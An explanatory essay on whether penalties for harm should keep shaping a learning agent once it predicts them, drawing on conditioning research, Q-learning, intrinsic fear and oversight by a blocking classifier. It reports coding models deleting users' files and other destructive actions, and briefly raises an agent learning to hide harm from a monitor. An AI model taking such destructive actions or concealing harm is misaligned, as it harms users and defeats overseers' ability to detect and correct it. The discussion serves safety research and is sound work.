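# Should penalties for harmful actions stop registering once the agent expects them?

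## What it means for a penalty to be expected

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents (animals, robots or computer programs) that learn how to act from rewards and punishments. Suppose a coding agent works on a user's computer. During training, a scoring program adds points when the agent finishes a job and subtracts ten whenever the agent deletes one of the user's files. At first the agent does not predict this penalty, but after many deletions it predicts the loss of ten points exactly. Many learning methods adjust an agent only in proportion to the error in its prediction, so the penalty then stops changing the agent, even though the scoring program still subtracts all ten points. Some researchers build agents that exempt penalties for harm from this rule, and others see no reason for an exception.

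The case has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

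The dispute is about harms that an agent foresees, and agents don't foresee every deletion they cause. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining why a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted some users' files. Most often the model was running without the usual protections, tried to redefine the system's name for the home directory to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. A penalty for that would be completely unexpected, and any ordinary learner would learn from it.

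### Value, policy and prediction error

A reward is a number that an agent receives after acting, and a penalty is a negative reward for a harmful action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities. Value is the total future reward, including penalties, that the agent predicts will follow from a situation or an action. The prediction error is the difference between the outcome the agent receives and the one it predicted.

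The idea that learning follows prediction error took its best-known form in psychology, in a model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Siegel and Allan, in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, count few models in experimental psychology as equally influential, and trace its use as far afield as social psychology and the study of color aftereffects. The rule fits on one line:

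$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

Here $V$ is the strength with which a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock, and $\Delta V$ is the change in that strength on one trial. The salience of the cue is $\alpha$ and that of the outcome is $\beta$. The term $\lambda$ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present. A shock has a positive $\lambda$ because $V$ measures how strongly the animal expects the shock, not how much it likes it. The term in brackets is the prediction error. With a single cue, each trial closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between $V$ and $\lambda$, so $\Delta V$ shrinks toward zero as $V$ approaches $\lambda$.

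The sum helps explain an experiment by Rescorla, described by the science news site Technology Networks. He gave two groups of animals the same number of pairings of tone and shock, but varied how far the shock depended on the tone. Only one group learned the relationship, so the number of pairings cannot account for the difference. The rule can, because the cage is also a cue. If shocks also arrive without the tone, the animal comes to expect them in the cage, which leaves little for it to learn from the tone. Leon Kamin had found a related effect, called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food from a light learns almost nothing about a tone that later accompanies the light.

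Because of blocking, the coding agent can predict penalties perfectly in training while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose it has learned to predict the penalty from one particular delete command, and its trainers then add tasks in which that command destroys folders clearly marked as the user's own work. The agent already predicts the penalty in full, so it learns nothing about the marking. When a different command would wipe the same folder, it may expect no penalty.

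The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event. Agents that act in sequence need a rule that also handles delayed consequences, and the standard choice is temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction partly on the prediction that follows it. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that sets engineering methods beside research on animals, give the version called Q-learning:

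$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

$Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The reward or penalty that follows is $r_{t+1}$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation in which the agent then finds itself. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. The "max" picks out the best action available in the new situation. The prediction error is $\delta_t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of it the agent absorbs at each step. If the job ends with the deletion, there is no future to add, and the error is simply the penalty minus the prediction. (One consequence of the "max" is that a folder where deletion is possible but avoidable carries none of the penalty in its value, since the rule assumes that the agent will do the best thing from there.)

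To turn values into behavior, Mahajan and Seymour use a common formula called softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the agent picks the highest-valued action nearly every time. At a higher temperature, the coding agent will still occasionally delete a file, even though it expects the penalty. The formula uses the action values $Q$ but not the prediction error $\delta$, so the full penalty still affects the agent's choices after its prediction error has fallen to zero.

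Once a prediction is right, repeating the situation doesn't change it. A post on brain-like AI, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, illustrates this with a worm that digs in a sandy seabed for minutes. As long as nothing contradicts the worm's predictions, there is no error and its synapses don't change. Only the rare moments when an outside signal overrides a prediction shape what the worm eventually predicts.

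### Why this is not habituation

People who hear that a penalty has "stopped registering" tend to think of someone who no longer notices a ticking clock. Biologists call that habituation: the decline of a response to a stimulus that is repeated. The definition in current use comes from Catharine Rankin and colleagues, who revised the standard account in 2009. As the review *Habituation to pain* notes, it excludes declines that come from tired muscles or from fatigue in the sense organs. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote the ten features on Rankin's list, which in plainer words are these:

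1. With repetition the response shrinks toward a stable level, sometimes after an initial rise.
2. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part.
3. Over several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response shrinks faster or further.
4. More frequent repetition makes the response shrink faster or further, and then recover faster.
5. Weaker stimuli bring a faster or larger decline, and very intense ones may bring no significant decline at all.
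6. Repetition can go on having an effect after the response has leveled off, for instance by delaying recovery.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a new stimulus of the same kind may still get a response.
8. A different stimulus in the middle of the series revives the response to the old one.
9. With repetition, that different stimulus loses its power to revive the response.
10. Some patterns of repetition leave effects that last for hours, days or weeks.

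The list originally described reflexes, in which the stimulus comes before the response. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, apply it to the consequences of behavior. Animals will work to switch on a light, but their effort falls markedly within a session, and fullness can't explain the decline because light isn't consumed. They propose that all reinforcers lose effect in this way but at different speeds, with lights and similar mild events at the fast end of a continuum and food, water and painful stimuli at the slow end. The placement of pain is a hypothesis, but it fits the fifth feature on the list.

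That feature is in some dispute. *Sensory stimulation for patients with disorders of consciousness*, a review of attempts to rouse such patients, cites other experimenters who did find habituation to intense stimuli. Part of the disagreement may come from when responses are measured. In computer simulations by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, responses to a strong stimulus declined less within a session than responses to a weak one. But when both groups were tested in a later session with the same medium stimulus, the group trained on the strong one responded less.

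The learning rule shows exactly how habituation differs from a vanishing prediction error. When an agent learns to predict a penalty of minus ten, $r$ stays at minus ten and $Q$ reaches minus ten, so the error is zero and the penalty keeps its full deterrent effect. Habituation would change $r$ itself. If the penalty came to register as minus two, each deletion would turn out better than the agent predicted, the errors would be positive, and $Q$ would climb from minus ten toward minus two, removing most of the deterrent.

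A habituated response returns after a break, whereas a prediction error that has reached zero stays there until the penalty or the prediction changes. A very intense stimulus may also resist habituation, but a penalty of any size can be predicted. In both learning rules, a fully predicted penalty of a thousand points cancels as completely as a penalty of one, so a designer cannot keep the error from reaching zero by choosing a larger fixed penalty.

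The boundary is less clear in animals. Wagner's 1981 model, which Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate, explains long-term habituation by expectation. In the model, each stimulus has a set of elements in memory, and presenting the stimulus excites only the elements at rest. A recent presentation leaves many of them temporarily unavailable, so the response declines within a session. Over several sessions, the surroundings come to predict the stimulus and make some of its elements unavailable before it arrives. If this is right, habituation should depend on place, and *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it sometimes does. So expectation may be one cause of habituation. It does not follow that everything an animal expects loses its force, since animals fear a tone most when they fully expect a shock to follow it.

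### Four ways a penalty can stop registering

The phrase covers at least four different events, and an exemption that makes sense for one may be useless or harmful for another.

When an agent expects a penalty, the surprise can disappear, as it does for the coding agent, whose prediction is correct and whose $\delta$ is zero. Taken literally, an exemption here would mean deleting the subtraction from the rule, so that every penalty lowered the value by the same amount forever. The predicted penalty for deleting a file would grow from ten points to twenty and eventually to a thousand, and the agent's values would no longer match the real penalties. Anyone who wants penalties to last needs a less crude method.

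A baseline can subtract the penalty. Many methods adjust the policy directly, and to make learning steadier they first subtract a baseline, which is the outcome that the agent could expect anyway. What remains is the advantage, the amount by which an action turned out better or worse than the baseline:

$$A = G - b$$

$G$ is the total reward that followed the action and $b$ is the baseline. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative one less. The baseline may be a learned value, which is again a prediction. It may also be the average score of several rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task sampled from the current policy. If every rollout deletes a file, each one loses ten points, the average also falls by ten, and the advantages are the same as if there had been no penalty, even if the agent predicts nothing. If even one rollout leaves the files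 alone, the penalty affects the advantages again. For the same reason, it matters little that OpenAI rewarded restraint while the imaginary trainers punish damage. Giving a bonus to every rollout that leaves the files alone differs by a constant from giving an equal penalty to every rollout that does not, and subtracting the average removes that constant.

An agent that has learned to expect a penalty for deleting files can later forget it. Once the agent stops deleting files, it no longer receives the penalty. In Q-learning with a simple table of values, the prediction stays intact because each update changes only the entry for the action just taken. A neural network uses one shared set of weights for all its predictions, so months of training on other tasks can change what it predicts about deletion. The penalty will surprise the agent again when it next deletes something, but by then a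 user has lost a file.

Last, the response to the stimulus itself can weaken, as in habituation. This doesn't happen in artificial agents unless someone builds it in, because code that subtracts ten points subtracts the same amount every time. It matters mainly for arguments from animals to machines, since a weakening response in a brain may have nothing to do with prediction error.

### Where the disagreement lies

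Few papers directly address whether expected penalties should still register, but many imply an answer through the learner they design. The first position is that penalties need no special treatment, because a predicted penalty stays in the agent's values and keeps steering its choices. The second gives penalties a lasting channel, such as the separate value system for punishment that Mahajan and Seymour describe, in which later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite a learned fear. The third, risk-sensitive learning, lets bad surprises change the agent more than good ones do. The fourth, constrained learning, sets a limit on harm and raises the penalty for as long as the agent exceeds it.

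Three unsettled factual questions bear on the choice. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains have some aversive signals that prediction never cancels. If they do, that would at least show that a working learner can contain such signals. It is also unclear whether a penalty that never fades makes an agent sensibly cautious or makes it avoid harmless things too. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that failing to reduce fear once uncertainty has passed may help explain persistent avoidance in anxiety disorders. Finally, a penalty applies only to harm that a monitor (the person or program inspecting the agent's behavior) detects, so a lasting penalty might teach the agent to do less harm or to hide it.

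## The case against an exemption: a predicted penalty still steers choice

The case for leaving penalties alone rests on the values that an agent has stored by the time its prediction errors reach zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent can finish a job in two ways. Deleting a folder of the user's files earns four points for speed and costs ten in penalty, a net result of minus six. Working around the folder earns one point. Since the job then ends, the Q-learning rule reduces to

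$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

With both values starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, the agent learns as follows.

| Times tried | Error when deleting | Value of deleting | Error when working around | Value of working around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −5.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −5.625 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| In the limit | 0 | −6 | 0 | 1 |

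The errors disappear, but the two values still differ by seven points. If the agent chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1, it now deletes the folder about once in 1,100 jobs. Without the penalty, the values would settle at four and one, and the agent would delete the folder in 95% of jobs.

The agent adjusts its estimate by half of each error, and these adjustments, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 and so on, add up to six, the whole net loss. If the hundredth deletion still produced a large error, the agent would still be misjudging the loss from deletion.

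If one deletion in 1,100 jobs is too many, the designer can raise the penalty. A penalty of fifteen points widens the gap to twelve, and the agent then deletes the folder about once in 163,000 jobs. The new prediction error also fades to zero, but the gap stays at twelve.

A reasonable objection to deterring harm this way is that a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. An agent that could earn more than eleven points by deleting the folder would come to prefer deletion. Someone who thinks no reward should justify certain harms will want another method. But the penalty would be the same size if every deletion took the agent by surprise, so the objection applies to fixed penalties in general and gives no reason to exempt them from prediction.

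### What an exemption would do to the values

The most literal exemption never subtracts the predicted penalty from the actual one, so the learned penalty grows with every deletion. Suppose the agent learns what each action earns in the ordinary way but keeps a separate estimate of its penalties and adds half of each new penalty to it. If each deletion carries a ten-point penalty, the estimate reaches 1,000 points after 200 deletions.

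The agent will delete less as the estimate grows, which slows the growth. Under softmax, the estimate then grows roughly with the logarithm of time, still without an upper limit. If the agent also tries random actions at a fixed rate, the estimate keeps growing linearly.

The estimate now depends on how often the agent has met a penalty as well as on how bad the harm was. This is a problem even for designers who might welcome an agent that becomes ever more averse to deleting files. A one-point penalty that the agent has met 1,000 times counts for 500 points, while a 500-point penalty that it has met once counts for 250, so an agent forced to choose between the two harms would pick the worse one.

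False alarms do further damage. Suppose the monitor wrongly penalizes one in a hundred jobs where the agent works around the folder. An ordinary learner lowers the value of working around it by 0.1 points on average, from 1 to 0.9. With the exemption, ten false alarms in 1,000 jobs lower the value by fifty points, and it keeps falling. The agent will eventually avoid any action the monitor has ever flagged by mistake, provided it takes that action often enough.

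A milder exemption subtracts only part of the prediction. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction subtracted and $P$ the estimate of a penalty $c$, counted as a positive number. The update can be written in two ways:

$$P \leftarrow P + \eta\,(c - \kappa P) = P + \eta\kappa\left(\frac{c}{\kappa} - P\right)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary learning with a penalty of $c/\kappa$ and a slower learning rate. If the agent subtracts half of its prediction, a ten-point penalty has the same effect as a twenty-point penalty learned at half the speed.

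The same happens if the designer adds a constant to each error so that it can never quite vanish. Say that every deletion brings an extra push of minus five. The update becomes

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q - 5)$$

and the value settles where the bracket is zero, at $r - 5$, which is minus eleven. An ordinary penalty of fifteen points would produce the same values at every step. (If the designer subtracts the constant from the results of both actions, both values fall by five and the gap between them stays at seven.)

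So these simple exemptions either make the agent's values grow without limit or have the same effect as a larger ordinary penalty. A useful exemption would have to change something else about the learner, such as what it forgets.

### Why a baseline does not cancel the penalty on average

A short proof shows that subtracting a baseline does not change, on average, how a penalty steers the agent's choices, even though the baseline already contains some of the loss the agent expects. This holds as long as the baseline is the same for every action the agent could take in the situation.

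Let $J$ be the agent's expected total reward. The policy gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises $J$ fastest, and the agent estimates it from samples:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $G - b$ is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline. The part that contains the baseline averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\big] = b\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

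The first step is to write the average as a sum over actions, using the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity. The probability weights then cancel with the denominators, leaving the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. This gradient is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline can be taken outside the sum only because it does not depend on the action, though it may vary between situations.

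The coding example makes this concrete. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting the folder, and let a single parameter $\theta$ control it through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for deleting and $-p$ for working around, so the average push on $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)(-6-b) - (1-p)\,p\,(1-b) = -7p(1-p)$$

The baseline cancels out of the average push, leaving the seven-point gap. When the agent deletes half the time, the average push is −1.75 with or without a baseline. Without one, the agent receives −3 after each deletion and −0.5 after each job where it works around the folder. With the expected outcome of −2.5 as the baseline, it receives −1.75 in both cases. Designers use baselines to reduce this variation between jobs.

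The proof is only about averages, which matters when an agent nearly always deletes the folder. At $p = 0.99$ the average push is only about −0.07, with or without a baseline. Without one, deletions supply most of the push, since each carries the full loss of six points. With the expected outcome as the baseline, a deletion is only 0.07 points worse than expected, and 99% of the learning comes from the one job in a hundred where the agent leaves the folder alone. The agent will learn almost nothing from a batch of samples that contains no such job. The average over many batches is still correct, but a designer with few samples may wait a long time to see it.

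### Why avoidance can outlast punishment

Animal experiments can test whether a learned prediction keeps steering behavior after the penalties stop. The standard example is still a 1953 study of dogs by Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes how the experimenters trained the dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that they had paired with shock. They then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without shock, which usually reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shock device was off for good.

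Older theories of learning had trouble explaining such behavior because they held that actions need reinforcement to persist, and a dog that avoids every shock receives no obvious reinforcement. In Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, the dog first learns to fear the buzzer, and relief from that fear then reinforces each jump. The jumping should therefore fade along with the fear, but it didn't. Solomon noted that his animals "learn to relax" at the warning signal, according to *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*. Kamin and colleagues later measured the change in rats by playing a shock-warning signal while the rats worked for food. The signal interrupted the work less after 27 trials of avoidance than after shorter training.

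Reinforcement learning can explain how avoidance continues after fear is lost. *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) gives one such explanation, which is easiest to follow in an actor-critic learner. The critic predicts the value of each situation, and the actor stores a preference for each action. The same prediction error trains both.

Suppose that after a few shocks the critic values the buzzer at −10. The dog jumps to the safe side, which has a value of zero. That is ten points better than the critic predicted, so the actor's preference for jumping gets stronger. The critic also raises the buzzer's value, because the buzzer now tends to lead to safety. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value rises to −5, then −2.5, and the errors that favor jumping shrink with it. Eventually the buzzer's value is about zero and the dog is calm.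 The actor still prefers jumping, because an error of zero leaves that preference unchanged. The error would turn negative and weaken the preference only if jumping began to go worse than expected.

A Q-learner would behave in much the same way for a slightly different reason. It would keep a value of minus ten for staying put because it never stays long enough after the shocks stop to update that value.

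The model also accounts for avoidance that begins after the danger is over. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that received an inescapable shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened a way over a barrier and turned off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next twenty trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping for many trials, but after 270 they were staying in the compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

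The model also predicts this slow decline. Now and then an animal jumps a little late and spends a moment in a place it expects to be dangerous. When nothing happens, the value it assigns to that moment rises, and it becomes a little more willing to linger. In the simulations, a learner prevented from jumping improved faster. Some fear could remain, as long as it had fallen far enough for the learner to start gathering experience again.

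For opponents of an exemption, this is the right way for a penalty to lose its hold. The prediction keeps steering the animal for a long time without any new punishment, and gives way only to evidence that the danger has passed. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues prove a general version of the point. Let $x$ be the probability an agent gives to a situation being safe, and $q$ the chance that a dangerous situation happens to do no harm. After one harmless visit the probability becomes

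$$\frac{x}{x + q(1-x)}$$

which is larger than $x$ whenever $x$ is above zero and both $x$ and $q$ are below 1. If the agent starts at 10% and half of all visits to a dangerous place do no harm, a single harmless visit raises the figure to 18%. But this also means that a coding agent whose scoring program breaks will slowly learn that deletion is free. It has no way to distinguish a harmless action from a harmful one that nobody penalizes.

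The model doesn't fit living creatures perfectly. Patients with anxiety disorders often don't show the gradual decline, and Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues suspect that some of them treat each harmless visit as a narrow escape. Fear also doesn't always go away with practice. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats could escape a shock by stepping onto a platform. After 8 or 20 days of training, the experimenters blocked the platform and played the warning tone without shock for four days. Both groups froze equally at first, but the rats with longer training froze more at the end. It makes sense that fear returned when the rats couldn't escape, since avoidance had kept them from learning what happens later in the tone, but the simple model doesn't explain why twelve more days of training made the fear harder to remove.

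A rival explanation is that avoidance is always reinforced. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, scanned the brains of 16 people who chose between actions to win a dollar or to avoid losing one. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to rewards, rose both when people won and when they avoided a loss. If avoiding a bad outcome is itself a reward, the dogs were rewarded for every jump. But even the better action prevented the loss only 60% of the time, so success remained partly a surprise. The experiment therefore can't show what happens once an animal avoids shock every time and fully expects to.

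Krypotos and colleagues found more direct evidence that predictions steer behavior in their own experiment. They showed people two shapes and followed only one of them with shock. They then removed the electrodes and gave participants a reaction-time task in which responses had no effect on the shapes. People were still faster to avoid the shape that had predicted shock and to approach the other one. A penalty was no longer possible, so the difference could only have come from what they had already learned.

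### Agents that expect their rewards

An exemption would make penalties depend less on expectation than they do in ordinary learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, went in the opposite direction and built simulated agents whose rewards themselves shrink as the agents come to expect them. The agents learn by Q-learning, but from an altered reward:

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

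The first term is the actual reward. The second compares that reward with the agent's expectation, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. The study tested many combinations of the three weights and judged each agent only by the actual reward it collected.

Most of the experiments used a grid where food added one point and poison subtracted one. The table gives the average totals for the best agent of each kind on a seven-by-seven grid.

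| What happens to the food | Actual reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Stays put, but each visit sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Expectation alone helped a good deal when the food moved, but did little while it stayed put. A smaller version of the task shows why. An ordinary agent that stays with the food comes to value the food's square at nearly 100, because it adds up all the meals to come. When the food moves, the agent waits at the empty square until that value has fallen. In the agent with both expectation and comparison, the square's value settles near one, so it soon falls below that of other squares once the food is gone.

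Comparison helped for another reason. Any square without food fell short of the aspiration level, so its value dropped below that of squares the agent hadn't tried, and the agent went exploring. This caused a problem on a larger grid, where food was harder to reach. Each meal sent the agent back to a starting area whose value kept falling, so it began to avoid the food to avoid being sent back. From a square beside the food, it took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding expectation prevented this, because a disappointment the agent already expected no longer counted in full.

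These agents' flexibility had other drawbacks. Too much weight on expectation lowered their total reward. When ten options were nearly equal, comparison brought no gain and left the agents with lower altered rewards, which the paper uses as a rough stand-in for unhappiness.

The results are evidence against the idea that a learner generally does better when outcomes keep their full effect. They are less informative about harm, because the study measured total reward rather than visits to poison and found the same pattern after the poison was removed.

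The formula also suggests that an exemption might be justified in tasks with many steps. In a one-step task such as the coding example, giving full weight to both the actual reward and the expectation only doubles the error to $2(r-Q)$, so the agent learns faster but still arrives at minus six. Over many steps, penalties lose most of their long-run force because the agent expects them. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary agent values a loss of one point at every future step at −100, while an agent with both terms at full weight values it at about −2. A designer who adopted such a reward would have reason to keep penalties for harm out of the expectation term.

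### Conditions the argument needs

Ordinary learners don't have that problem, but the case for leaving them alone still rests on several assumptions, one of which is that the agent keeps sampling the alternatives. A learner that estimates the value of each action needs only one deletion to rate deleting below working around the folder. But a learner that adjusts its policy directly, and has never worked around the folder, has nothing better to compare the deletion with.

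The agent must also remember the penalty, and a neural network that goes on learning other tasks may not.

The value must also be accurate for the case at hand. Suppose the agent can't tell the user's folders from temporary ones, and four in five deletions are harmless and earn four points. Deleting then earns two points on average, which beats the one point for the workaround. That value is still two points too low for each temporary folder and eight points too high for each of the user's. These errors average out to zero, so the value stays near two and the agent keeps deleting until it learns to tell the folders apart.

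Finally, the baseline must not include the penalty for the action being evaluated. If a designer used the agent's own prediction for each action as the baseline, it would be minus six for deleting and one for working around. Both advantages would be zero, and the seven-point gap would disappear from the gradient. Using the average score of a small group of rollouts as the baseline causes a weaker form of this problem, because the average includes each rollout's own penalty.

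## The case for an exemption: agents forget harms they no longer meet

An agent that has learned to avoid a harm stops producing examples of it. If its values come from a neural network, training on other work can then wear the predicted penalty down until the agent tries the harmful action again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. (The term refers to the loss of old knowledge and applies to harmless subjects too.)

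Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw random samples for training, but this only delays forgetting. Suppose the coding agent deletes a user's files in 100 of its first 10,000 jobs and then stops. If the buffer keeps everything, 1% of the stored jobs contain a deletion at that point, and 0.01% do after a million jobs. Most buffers have a fixed size and discard the oldest steps, so the share eventually falls to zero.

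Supporters of a lasting penalty can therefore accept that a predicted penalty steers an agent's choices, but they argue that the prediction may not last in a neural network.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first released in 2016) demonstrated the problem in a game simple enough to solve on paper. In Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill that rises to the right earns more points per turn the higher it stands. Each turn it moves a step left or right, with some random noise, and the game ends if it falls off either edge. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and turn back whenever the player goes beyond it.

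Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It soon found a good policy and avoided falling, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and walked off the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. They compare such a learner to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to remember that it shouldn't.

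Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. The designer only has to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. Training then runs as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores each step in its ordinary replay buffer.
2. When a catastrophe ends an episode, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
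3. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output the probability, between 0 and 1, that a catastrophe is near.
4. The program multiplies this probability by a fixed number, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the target toward which the Q-network learns.

Writing $F$ for the fear model's output and $k$ for the fear factor, the new target is

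$$y = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - k\,F(s_{t+1})$$

The Q-network still learns from the error $y - Q(s_t,a_t)$, which shrinks to zero as its estimates come to account for the fear penalty. But the danger buffer never discards its examples, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Those examples make up half of every batch used to train the fear model, however long ago the last catastrophe happened. The exemption therefore applies to the memory of the penalty and doesn't change the learning rule.

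Suppose the coding agent has gone a year without deleting anything, and its Q-network no longer reflects the penalty. It opens a user's folder and prepares a delete command, as it did before past deletions. With a fear factor of ten and a fear-model output of 0.8, the target drops by eight points before the user has lost a file. This only helps if the warning comes early enough. When Lipton and colleagues tried a short fear radius in Cart-Pole, some runs lasted for millions of steps while others failed often. In the runs that failed often, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. They settled on a radius of 20.

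In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, and in Cart-Pole they far outperformed the plain DQN. The researchers also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN scored no points in several thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The Freeway result is weak evidence about forgetting, because the DQN had never learned the game. The extra penalty probably helped by providing frequent feedback in a game that seldom gives points.

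A lasting memory of harm does not guarantee safety. In Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear earned more points than the others but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents had found a way to trade lives for points. The fear factor is a finite penalty, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

Intrinsic fear can also reduce an agent's reward. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, a learner with a perfect fear model loses at most $k\epsilon$ in average reward, where $k$ is the fear factor. With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the limit is 0.005 points per step. With the factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, a large part of the highest possible reward. The limit allows the largest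 losses in work that has to happen close to danger, such as the paper's example of a robot barber rewarded for a close shave.

The memory is also slow to give way when the danger has passed. Because the fear model draws equally from both buffers, its ideal output for a state is

$$F = \frac{d}{d+u}$$

where $d$ is the state's share of the danger buffer and $u$ its share of the safe one. Imagine that a folder once held user files but now holds only temporary ones. If it accounts for 10% of the danger buffer and has come to account for 5% of the safe buffer, the fear model should still put the chance of a catastrophe at 67%.

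### Large penalties that did not bring harm to zero

A designer might hope that a big enough penalty would keep working despite some forgetting. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested very large penalties for catastrophes they had defined themselves in three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

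At first a person watched each agent and blocked every catastrophic action. Some agents then lost this protection but received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe never paid. (In Space Invaders the software cut every reward and penalty to plus or minus one, which ruled out a penalty of that size.)

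Penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with neither penalties nor protection, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But the penalized agents' catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

This could have happened because the agents chose their actions partly at random, or because their networks kept forgetting. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent that still had its protection attempted a catastrophic action. They used these attempts to estimate the harm it would have done without the protection. They then switched off the randomness, the learning or both. The table gives the average number of attempts per episode.

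| How the agent chooses | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness from the agent's choices increased its attempts at catastrophic actions. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and removing the randomness as well cut them to zero. So chance explains some of the attempts, and continued learning explains most of them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 30%, as one would expect if it kept forgetting the penalty and relearning it. Forgetting is the most natural explanation, although switching off learning shows only that updates to the network cause the lapses, and an update can disrupt a policy without erasing a memory. These results suggest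 that a still larger penalty probably would not have solved the problem.

Saunders and colleagues preferred to keep the protection in place permanently. They trained a classifier to imitate the human overseer's decisions, and it kept blocking actions after the overseer had left. With the classifier in place, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, they died 0.0001 times per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

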